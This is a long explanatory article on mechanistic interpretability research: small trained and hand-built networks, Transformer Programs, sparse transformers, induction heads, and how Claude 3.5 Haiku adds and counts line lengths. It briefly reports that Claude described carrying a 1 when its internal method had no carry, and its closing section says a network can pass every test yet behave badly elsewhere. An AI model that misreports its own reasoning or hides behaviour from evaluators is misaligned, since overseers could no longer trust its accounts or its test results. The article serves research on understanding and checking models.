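The explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for checking the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing coefficients in the four safe regions, and 11 for each of the two near-equalities. ARC thinks training probably needed about that much optimisation to find the network, so it is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

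Checking every region is feasible only because there are so few, and their number grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, which handles three numbers, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the work and is less sure that the result counts as full understanding.

### The 432-parameter network

The next network has 16 internal values, handles lists of ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that five of the 16 values have readable roles. One approximately tracks the largest number up to the step before last. Others compute the largest number with one of the recent numbers left out.

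These leave-one-out maximums can be used to find the second-largest number. For 4, 9, 7, leaving out the 4 or the 7 gives a maximum of 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 7, the second largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that is right 99% of the time.

The hand-built network is better than the trained one, but it doesn't explain how the trained one works. It needs 22 internal values where the trained network has 16, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's values to any in the hand-built version. The other 11 values are mostly more densely connected, and the approximation errors grow as the roles get more complicated. ARC invited others to find a way to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does.

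At least two readers attempted the challenge. One found that a simple formula, based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, closely fitted four of the internal values (R² = 0.992), but had not worked out how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

Another reader, Keane, got further. When Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that its errors come from interference by the smaller numbers. Keane described the internal values as moving along a spiral as the network reads the list, with the angle recording the position. An adjustment about a quarter of the size separates cases where the largest number comes first from those where the second largest does. Removing almost any of the internal values hurt accuracy badly.

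Keane then tried to get closer to ARC's standard by working out which ReLUs are active at each step. Once those are fixed, the remaining computation is linear, and all the steps can be combined into a single matrix. This is progress in describing the network, but neither reader produced the estimate ARC had asked for, and Keane was unsure of having "exactly followed the brief".

ARC has since offered prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 for methods that address a related problem, estimating the outputs of random networks from their weights (*Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*). According to *Returning to ARC*, a post by the organisation's executive director, the eventual aim is to find explanations of this kind automatically and use them to detect and correct misalignment.

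ARC's standard is probably stricter than many uses of interpretability require. Someone who knows that a network sorts by looking for the next larger number can predict a lot about it without being able to calculate its error rate. But anyone who wants to promise that a model almost never does something needs an account of its errors, and that is already too hard to produce for a network with 432 parameters.

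### Replacing part of a trained network by hand

ARC's 22-value network does the same job as the trained one in a different way. A hand-built network is more informative when it copies the structure that researchers think they have found in a trained network. Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021) for InceptionV1, an image classifier with units that respond to curves at particular angles. They traced how earlier layers detect short lines and combine them into curves, then wrote the weights for artificial curve detectors by hand. These responded to curves much as the trained units did.

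Rebuilding the curve detectors shows that the account of how they work is detailed enough to build from, which a verbal description often isn't. Nanda and colleagues did something similar with modular addition. But curves are an unusually convenient case, because people already know what a curve is and can generate as many examples as they like. The curve detectors are also a small part of the classifier, and rebuilding them reveals little about how it tells one breed of dog from another.

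### Several explanations for one network

Even a successful replacement doesn't prove that an explanation is the only one. Take a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that computes

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

One person might say that the first unit checks for "a and not b", the second checks for "b and not a", and the output is true if either unit is. Another might say that the network calculates the distance between two numbers. Both accounts correctly predict the output and the value of each unit on all four inputs.

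Méloux and colleagues studied this problem systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* (2025), using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and more than one algorithm could pass the usual causal tests.

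This problem also affects programs. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that two RASP programs may compile to the same weights, and then no decoder could identify which one was the source. Huang and colleagues got different programs from the same network by changing how strongly they penalised length, although the programs were often similar.

The experiments with different random starts are more encouraging. Ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different circuits after pruning, but all ten gave the same program. The program leaves out which layer or head performs each step, so it ignores differences that don't affect the algorithm. The programs still differed on other tasks. Nine networks that reversed a string gave four different programs, and ten sorting networks gave two programs even though they shared one circuit.

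Some of this variety is real, as with the clock and pizza algorithms. The study that named them also found networks that instead used "a variety of even more complex procedures", according to a summary by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics. Two conflicting explanations may both be right if they describe separate networks, but if they describe the same network, researchers need an experiment that can tell them apart.

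### Explanations that stop working on new inputs

One way to do that is to test new inputs. In the two-input example, testing only 0 and 1 would not reveal the difference, but setting a to 0.5 and b to 0 makes the network output 0.5, which fits the distance account and makes no sense as a true-or-false answer.

Huang and colleagues could decompile three networks only for inputs up to length 50. On longer inputs, the extracted programs stopped matching the networks, apparently because layer normalisation starts to matter there. The researchers therefore couldn't use the programs to explain why the networks fail on long inputs, which is what someone would most want to learn from them.

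Friedman and colleagues had found the same problem with other kinds of simplification in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained transformers on tasks that included nested brackets and code completion, then simplified the networks' internal representations, for example by keeping only the most important directions or by grouping similar values together. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on familiar kinds of data but less well on new kinds.

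Sometimes the original network handled the new data correctly and the simplified version didn't, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have underestimated the network. In other cases the simplified version did better than the original. This second kind of mismatch is more dangerous, because the simplified version would lead people to trust the original network in situations where it fails.

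## Networks trained under constraints that make them readable

A simplified copy of a network can behave differently from the original. Some researchers avoid this by restricting the network during training so that people can read it directly. The network still learns its mechanism from data, but the restrictions limit it to mechanisms that people might be able to follow. This leaves it unclear whether an unrestricted network would have learned anything similar.

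### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted a transformer so that a script could translate it into Python after training. As in Tracr, every variable has its own space in the residual stream. Most variables are categorical, meaning each holds one of a fixed set of values, such as a letter or a position. An attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. For each query value, it learns one key value to match, and it copies from the nearest position with that key value. Another type of head counts matches, and each MLP is a lookup table with two inputs.

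Gradient descent works in small steps, but a head's choice of which variable to read is discrete. During training, each head therefore uses a weighted mix of the options. Lowering a temperature setting gradually pushes each mix towards a single option. At the end of training, the researchers keep the most likely option for each choice.

One program has two heads. Given a, 1, b, 2, b, 2, a, it should output 1, the number that followed the earlier a. One head copies the preceding token to each position, and the other finds a number whose preceding token was an a. This is an induction head, which gradient descent found without anyone specifying it. The program was right on every new example.

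Friedman and colleagues also tried seven tasks from the original RASP work, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. On five of them, the best program got more than 99% of output tokens right. The lowest accuracy was 75.7%, on listing letters in order of frequency. The programs were often clumsy. One sorting program was about 300 lines long and relied partly on rules of thumb, such as looking for a 1 when filling the early positions and a 4 when filling the later ones.

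Ordinary transformers did better on most of the tasks, and in the hardest setting the accuracy gap was over 50%. But the Transformer Program scored higher than a small ordinary transformer at finding names of people, places and organisations in news sentences, with an F1 score of 76.1 against 70.5. Friedman and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to training, since for many tasks they could write a perfect Transformer Program that training didn't find.

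### What the programs turned out to do

Three years later, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 of these networks and scored complete answers as well as single tokens. The best networks for four of the tasks scored as follows:

| Task | Tokens right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Counting each value's occurrences | 100% | 100% |
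| Matching two kinds of brackets | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Adding numbers of up to two digits | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Even the perfect score for counting was misleading. Given seven 4s, one counting program answered six. Its code showed that the program had counted seven correctly but had no label for seven among its possible answers, because no training example had that answer. Seven values drawn evenly from six symbols have a 1 in 46,656 chance of all being the same, so a random test will probably miss the problem. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks, which then got all 335,922 possible inputs right.

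That is a good case for readable networks, but reading the code didn't always lead to a fix. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, a ranking program should have answered 4, 3, 1 and instead answered 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second place:

| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

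The program had counted the 4s correctly and then used the count incorrectly. A larger network, retrained with more ties in its data, made a different mistake, answering 4, 1, 1. Both programs have over 2,000 lines of Python, and Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors without recovering either program's full method. So a network can be too complicated to understand even when every step is there to read.

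Partway through training, while its choices were still blends, one of their addition networks got 90.5% of sums right, but the Python program extracted at that point got 14.2%. The network was evidently relying on the blends, so forcing it to choose broke its method. By the end of that training run, accuracy was 56.1%.

Later variants haven't clearly solved this. On frequency ranking, Adaptive Transformer Programs, a 2025 successor by Lee and colleagues, got 65.0% of tokens right, against 81.8% for the original method. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, extended program extraction to tasks with continuous intermediate values by fitting formulas to a network they had trained towards discrete choices. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, search for a C-RASP program that fits the examples, without training a network.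 They then use a model checker to prove facts about the program, such as that it accepts exactly the same strings as another program. This took at most 300 seconds per benchmark, but a program found this way isn't evidence of what a trained transformer has learned.

### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) used a looser restriction that still allows a network to model ordinary text, in this case Python code. After every training step, the OpenAI team kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. Over the first half of training, they reduced the number of weights they kept, until the sparsest models had about one non-zero weight in 1,000. Each unit can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading a feature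 over many numbers.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do it, freezing all other nodes at their average values. A node is a very small unit, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. The remaining circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They then counted the circuit's connections. At any given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with nearly all its weights non-zero) that predicted code equally well.

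The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works like this:

1. The first MLP computes two values at each token. One is positive at any opening quotation mark. The other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first value as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second value from there. A positive result favours closing with a double mark, and a negative result favours a single one.

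Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, much as the fraction network averages its "is x" slot, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. A flat list with one opening bracket among 10 tokens and a nested list with two among 20 both average 0.1, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did.

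The researchers chose these circuits partly because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### What sparsity costs

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, partly because their scattered non-zero weights don't fit into the dense blocks of numbers that chips multiply fastest. According to Gao and colleagues, an H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations per second when multiplying dense blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post about the same project, calls the extra computing "terrible". It also treats having to train a new model as a drawback, accepted because the method gives such clean circuits.

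For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. But larger models are still hard to keep readable, and Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

### Are the small circuits faithful?

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the search for small circuits could also find circuits that weren't there. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough to do this correctly more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for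 choosing "he" or "she".

A more worrying result came from prompts with two names, where the correct pronoun matches the first. Every prompt used in the search paired a male name with a female one, so "match the first name's gender" and "use the opposite of the second name's gender" gave the same answers. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been using the second rule. The search still often returned a circuit that used the second rule, and which rule it found depended on the random start.

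A reader of Drori's post suggested that the cause is the search's ability to remove many nodes at once, which lets it pick nodes whose effects cancel out, like the x and −x in Gupta and colleagues' three-component network. Removing random or deliberately awkward subsets of nodes would make this harder.

Drori criticizes the search for circuits, not sparse training. The criticism applies less directly to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori mostly set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average values, and concedes that using averages might have given more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues also checked that removing a circuit's nodes from the intact model badly hurt the model's performance. They accept that their circuits don't meet the strictest tests, in which any node outside the circuit can take any value it normally has.

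Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by testing one weight at a time. They removed a weight, had a language model write a short rule for when the weight's absence mattered, and restored the weight only where the rule applied. One rule was about words for speaking, such as "called" and "shouted". A weight passed if applying its rule undid at least 75% of the damage and applying the opposite rule undid at most 25%. On new text, 15% of the non-zero weights in an OpenAI model passed reliably, as did 9.6% in Drori's sparse model. The figure was 1.5% for Drori's dense model, which had the same architecture and training text, and 0.4% for a small Pythia model.

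So sparse training does make individual weights easier to interpret, regardless of any flaws in the circuit search. But most of the non-zero weights still had no short rule for when they matter, and such a rule doesn't explain what a weight does.

### Limiting how many neurons fire

The Sparse Transformer, which Korznikov and colleagues released in October 2026, leaves the weights alone and restricts the activations. Each MLP computes

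output = V_out × TopK(ReLU(V_in × x)),

where TopK keeps the K most active neurons and sets the others to zero. If only a few of many neurons can fire at once, each has reason to specialise.

The researchers trained 35 five-layer models on short children's stories, varying K and the width M, the number of MLP neurons as a multiple of the residual stream's size. Loss on new text closely followed

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015).

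By this formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 does not reduce accuracy if the MLP also becomes about 2.3 times wider. Widening has limits, though, since nearly 23% of the neurons in the widest model with K at 8 almost never fired.

The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, eight of which fire at each token. On an interpretability test of the kind used for autoencoder features, 100 of its neurons averaged 86.6%, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The dense model reached that loss with an eighth as many neurons, which gives some idea of how many extra neurons readability required here. A dense model of the same width scored only 66.7%, so most of the gain came from sparsity.

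For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. Some responded to single words, some responded to hunger, and some made verbs more likely. For 14 of 15 other prompts, circuits of at most 50 neurons also reached this standard. These circuits contain only MLP neurons, so they don't explain what the attention heads do.

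Because the neurons are known, they can serve as a reference for sparse autoencoders and transcoders. On this model, the transcoder matched the neurons' output directions better than the autoencoder did. That result is surprising, because the test should have suited the autoencoder. The MLP's output is a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192, and the autoencoder was set to use eight active features from a dictionary of that size. It also received the MLP's output as its input, while the transcoder had to predict that output from the MLP's input. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that having to imitate the computation rules out some convenient but wrong sets of features.

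The transcoder had an advantage because it had the same form as the MLP it was copying. When its K was changed from 8 to 4, the forms no longer matched exactly, and the gap was similar (cosine similarities of 0.661 and 0.378). But an MLP in an ordinary language model is much harder to copy, as the poor Jacobian match on Gemma 3 4B suggests.

### Does the lesson hold for ordinary networks?

For Transformer Programs, the restriction clearly changes the mechanism, since the addition network lost most of its accuracy when it could no longer use blends. It is less clear whether the restriction changes the mechanism in weight-sparse models. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to make their largest errors on the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models with different random starts. The long-list trick also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Networks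 can fail in the same way for different reasons, but the trick was found by reading a sparse model's circuit, so its success on dense models is the best sign so far that the two kinds of model count brackets similarly.

Gao and colleagues also tried to link sparse and dense models directly. They took a four-layer dense model and trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention layer and MLP. Training rewarded matching the dense model's predictions even when a run started in one model and finished in the other.

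They then gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's "quote type" value to the one for a single mark. When they translated this change across the bridge to the dense model, it became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit to the value for whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

These edits show that the dense model has a direction for the type of quotation mark and uses it to choose an answer. They don't show that it finds the opening mark as the sparse model does, or that the other steps match. A model can rely on a program's variables without following the program, as with GPT-2 in the Tracr-Injection experiments. The sparse model had learned to imitate this dense model, so the result doesn't show that sparse models trained on their own share the dense model's mechanisms. A stronger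 test would translate edits to every node in a sparse circuit into the dense model and check that each has the predicted effect.

Korznikov and colleagues worked in the other direction and trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to copy one of their sparse MLPs, which had 8,192. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. One combined parts of the body, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. Superposition predicts this mixing, but the dense MLP was trained to copy a sparse one, so the result doesn't show whether the dense MLPs in ordinary language models are also compressed versions of something sparse.

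*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing dense model and approximates a weight matrix W as the product of two matrices, A and B, that are mostly zeros. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. On models up to Qwen3.5-27B, the resulting circuits needed fewer connections than transcoder circuits to reach the same sufficiency and necessity.

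Because the method approximates the model's own weights, it is less able to substitute a different mechanism. In the larger models, however, Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix at a time. Replacing every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small required further training to correct the accumulated errors. The new units also take the dense model's original activations as input, and those are no easier to interpret.

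## What has been found inside large language models

Training a restricted network doesn't show what an unrestricted one would have learned, so researchers also have to look inside ordinary language models. They have done this in most detail for copying, addition and counting. In each case, studies of small networks had already suggested what they might find.

### Copying with induction heads

Language models also contain induction heads like the one found in a Transformer Program. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and "Mrs" appears again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in 2021 from the weights of two-layer transformers without MLPs. As in the Transformer Program, a previous-token head in an early layer records at "Dursley" that the preceding token was "Mrs", and the induction head in a later layer attends to the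 position with that record.

A one-layer transformer can't do this, because an attention score depends only on the two tokens it compares, and not on the token before either of them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, gave one-layer models a way around this by blending each token's key with its neighbour's:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1),

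where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. These models then became much better at using context, which they otherwise barely do.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In nearly all their models, this gap jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed. A gap of 0.4 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times higher at the 500th token than at the 50th.

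In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads removed almost all of the gap. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, so for those they relied on timing and examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head matched words across English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same structure as the current one, such as a month followed by an animal. Both heads also passed the basic test of copying random tokens.

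*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves by construction that the two-layer circuit can handle such loose matches. When the attention weights are very large, the circuit counts only exact matches of the last few tokens. With smaller weights, it also counts partial matches, much as older statistical language models fell back on shorter phrases when they had never seen the longer one. Like other constructions, this shows only that large models could work this way.

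### How much of in-context learning they explain

"In-context learning" usually means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, which Olsson and colleagues' measure doesn't test directly. Yin and Steinhardt tested it in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), comparing induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads carry a summary of the task, much like the task vectors that Skianis and Likas's frontier models wrote into weights.

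To find function-vector heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. They then replace one head's output with its average from unshuffled prompts. The head's score is

P(right answer with the replacement) − P(right answer without it).

Many heads score fairly high as both types, so ablating one type also removes some of the other. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated the top induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads reduced it a lot. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, ablating induction heads had a larger effect than ablating function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference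 shrank as the models got larger.

The few-shot comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt chose those heads for their effect on correct answers, though on tasks not used for testing. They chose induction heads for how they attend to random tokens. But this difference in selection doesn't explain why removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads.

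Induction heads may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps models learn the more complex one. They did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

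The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads also depends on how the model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that models rely more on induction heads if they gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly, though function-vector heads still mattered more for few-shot tasks. Even simple copying can depend on MLPs as well as attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that in Pythia-70M, removing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

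Studying small networks therefore led researchers to a circuit that they keep finding in larger models. The further claim that this circuit accounts for most in-context learning looks wrong for few-shot tasks in models with more than a billion parameters.

### Addition without a carry

Someone writing an addition network by hand would probably start with the method taught in school, carrying the 1 in a sum like 36 + 59. Researchers got the idea for a different method, called the clock, from small networks trained on modular addition. The clock method adds angles on a circle.

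*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that three language models use a version of the clock. The models represent each number on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles. The line tracks the number's size. For example, a circle with a period of ten puts 6, 16 and 26 at the same point on that circle. In the model the study describes layer by layer, MLPs 14 to 18 turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and later layers convert that into an answer. At some layers, a nine-parameter description of the activations fitted them better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions.

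The study used activation patching to find which MLPs and attention layers mattered most. For the other two models, the main evidence is that they also contain a helix for a + b, which the study calls "compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm". That seems too strong, because a helix for the sum shows how a model stores the answer, and the model could have looked the answer up in a memorised table first. The clock and pizza networks had a similar ambiguity, since both put numbers on circles but combined them differently.

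Researchers at Anthropic did find something like a table in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, the model runs two processes in parallel:

- One estimates the size of the answer. It combines "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92".
- The other works out the last digit. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to "ends in 5".

Together these give 95. The estimate can be rough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so 95 is the closest one to anything between 90 and 100. No step carries a 1, but when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying a 1.

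The last-digit feature is also active outside arithmetic problems. In one academic citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature to choose the last digit.

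It is weaker evidence that the model contains a lookup table. The researchers found these features with a cross-layer transcoder, and in Lange and colleagues' experiment, that kind of transcoder turned a two-step calculation into a lookup table that the network did not contain. Changing a feature shows how it affects the answer, but not how the model computed that answer. Anthropic itself says the method reveals only "a part of what happens".

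The helix and the two processes may also partly describe the same mechanism. The line in a helix gives a rough size, and a circle with a period of ten gives the last digit. Nobody seems to have checked whether both descriptions fit a single model. Either way, the small trained networks were a better guide to large models than the school method was, because they suggested that models would track where numbers fall in repeating cycles.

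### Counting on a curve

In text with a fixed line width, a new line starts when the next word won't fit. To predict this, a language model needs the number of characters in the current line, the line width, and the length of the next word, but tokens don't come labelled with their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this prediction. In one prompt, the line has 42 characters, the limit is 50, and "aluminum" with its space and full stop would add ten more, so the model should break the line.

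Gurnee and colleagues averaged Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations for every count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, with six dimensions capturing 95% of the variation. A programmer might instead store the count as a single number, as Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting network seemed to do, or give every possible count its own slot, as Tracr often does.

They tested the curve by replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they replaced only the six dimensions. Erasing those dimensions seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

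A single number would make it hard to detect the end of a line. An attention head compares the count with the line width by multiplying vectors. If both were single numbers, a count of 42 would score 42 × 50 = 2,100 against a width of 50, but 4,200 against a width of 100, where the line is less than half full. On a circle, the head can rotate one value before comparing it with the other. In a simplified two-dimensional version, the score for count i and width k is

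cos(ω(k − i − d)),

where ω is the angle per character. As long as the values cover less than a full turn, the score is highest when the line has exactly d characters left.

Percepta's hand-built lookup solved a similar problem with the key (2j, −j²), which also needs a second dimension. The key's values grow with the square of the address, which would be awkward in a language model with layer normalisation, whereas points on a curve can stay about the same distance from zero. Someone who thought about comparing counts, as well as storing them, might therefore have predicted that one dimension wouldn't be enough.

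The rest of the mechanism is messier. Several heads detect the end of the line using different values of d, because one head would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Five heads in the first layer compute the character count by roughly multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of four characters, then correcting for unusually long or short tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues used this account to disrupt the model. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium prompt drew attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the other 179 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

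The researchers did not calculate what share of the behaviour their account explains. A simple rule based on the space left on the line and the length of the next token separated line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Some of the errors occur because the model does not know the next word. The account also does not explain how the model combines the widths of earlier lines or how it handles words made of several tokens.

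### Superposition

The counting study also offers some evidence on superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the character count, packed into about six dimensions. As in the toy models, the features' directions overlap, so a detector for one count also responds weakly to some distant counts. The softmax in the attention heads mostly removes this interference.

However, these features all represent a single quantity, and usually only about two are active at a time, whereas the superposition hypothesis is mainly about unrelated features. Erasing the counting dimensions had little effect on tokens other than line breaks, which suggests the model doesn't use them for much else. The toy models would predict this for an important feature that is nearly always active, as the character count is in this kind of text.

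The study shows overlapping directions in a commercial language model, but the researchers already knew which quantity to look for. It doesn't show how much the model's other features overlap.

### When another model has the same mechanism

For Trott, two mechanisms must at least do the same job to count as the same. Matches in the other four senses (timing, position, connections and weights) can strengthen the case. Induction heads do well by this standard, since they do the same job in many models, form at similar times, tend to be at similar depths, and work with previous-token heads. Trott suggests this is partly because repeated tokens are directly useful for predicting text, so learning to copy them helps any language model.

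The timing of induction heads' formation is somewhat predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that batch size and context length predict when the heads form, regardless of model size. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that training a simplified transformer stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. Only three of these dimensions accounted for the induction head, and the time it took to form grew with the square of the context length.

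There is less evidence from other models about counting. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated part of the line-break study on open models and found features that respond most strongly at particular positions in a line, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some models were much better at the task than others, and size alone didn't explain the difference.

Comparing weights or activations directly is harder, because two models can store the same information in different coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on one network and applied it to another that had learned the same task from a different random start. McCann ran this test on both a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained to track nested brackets, and nine versions of Pythia-70M, which is about 680 times larger. At most places inside the networks, the reconstructions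 were worse than always guessing the average activation.

McCann then looked for the rotation R that best lined up the two sets of activations, by minimising

‖A₂R − A₁‖.

After the rotation, the autoencoder explained 97–99% of the variation in the bracket networks and 85–99% in Pythia. The rotations looked random, so anyone who compared the raw coordinates would have concluded that the networks had little in common.

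But networks that match well after rotation can still use different mechanisms. In Pythia, the activity of matching autoencoder features had an average correlation of only 0.25–0.44. McCann removed each component from one bracket network and used the effect to predict what removing it would do in the others. The correlations were only 0.52–0.69, even though the networks' outputs were nearly identical.

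The bracket network also resembled a hand-written solution only in outline. One head averages +1 for every opening bracket and −1 for every closing one, and the MLP multiplies the average by the number of tokens to get the depth. After three opening brackets and one closing one, the average is 1/2 and the depth is 1/2 × 4 = 2. A programmer could easily have written this algorithm, but McCann's hand-written version needed three heads and 15 MLP neurons, while ACDC kept six of the trained network's eight heads, and the trained network used all 256 neurons in each MLP.

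Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer findings between much larger models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They took a direction that makes one model refuse requests, used a linear map to translate it into another model's activations, and measured how well it worked there. When the map was fitted on ordinary questions, the translated direction had 54% of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102%, while random directions had almost no effect.

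The 54% is probably the more informative result. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A map fitted on both kinds of prompt already includes information about that difference in the second model, so it should transfer the direction fairly well even if the two models produce refusals in different ways. Finding a shared direction also reveals little about the steps that produce it.

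### Finding what researchers already know

All these studies have a selection problem, because researchers tend to look for mechanisms they can already describe. The helix study took its proposed algorithm from earlier work on modular addition. Gurnee and colleagues began by looking for a one-dimensional counter and made little progress, because they "did not understand" what they were looking for. A linear readout of the character count was very accurate (R² = 0.985), so they could easily have reported that the model stores the count as a single number.

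They found the curve only after finding the counting features, using a method that learns features without researchers having to specify what to look for. Such methods reduce the selection problem but don't remove it, since someone still has to work out what the features do. In the open models, T-Tech found that automatically generated descriptions often missed the features' role in counting.

Researchers also choose which behaviours to study. Gurnee and colleagues recommend tasks that models do consistently well and that appear often in training, since these are more likely to have clear mechanisms. This advice is sensible, but it probably makes the published examples clearer than average. The available models are not a representative sample of possible models either, because, as Trott points out, companies and researchers build them for their own purposes.

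The models in the most detailed studies are also well behind the frontier. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024 and was a small, fast model for its time, though Anthropic has not published its size. Yin and Steinhardt ran ablations on models of up to 7 billion parameters, the newest of which came out in 2023. Armstrong and colleagues studied models of up to 72 billion, but only by testing single directions. These studies mostly examine how a model predicts one token. Frontier models, however, often solve hard problems by writing thousands of tokens of reasoning, and could spread a method over many of those tokens.

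## What transparent networks can show about hidden goals and safety guarantees

Many researchers study the inside of language models to learn whether a model behaves well for the reasons its developers hope. Building transparent networks settles one small part of this question. People can build a network that passes every test its evaluators run but behaves badly elsewhere, so passing tests cannot prove that a network is safe.

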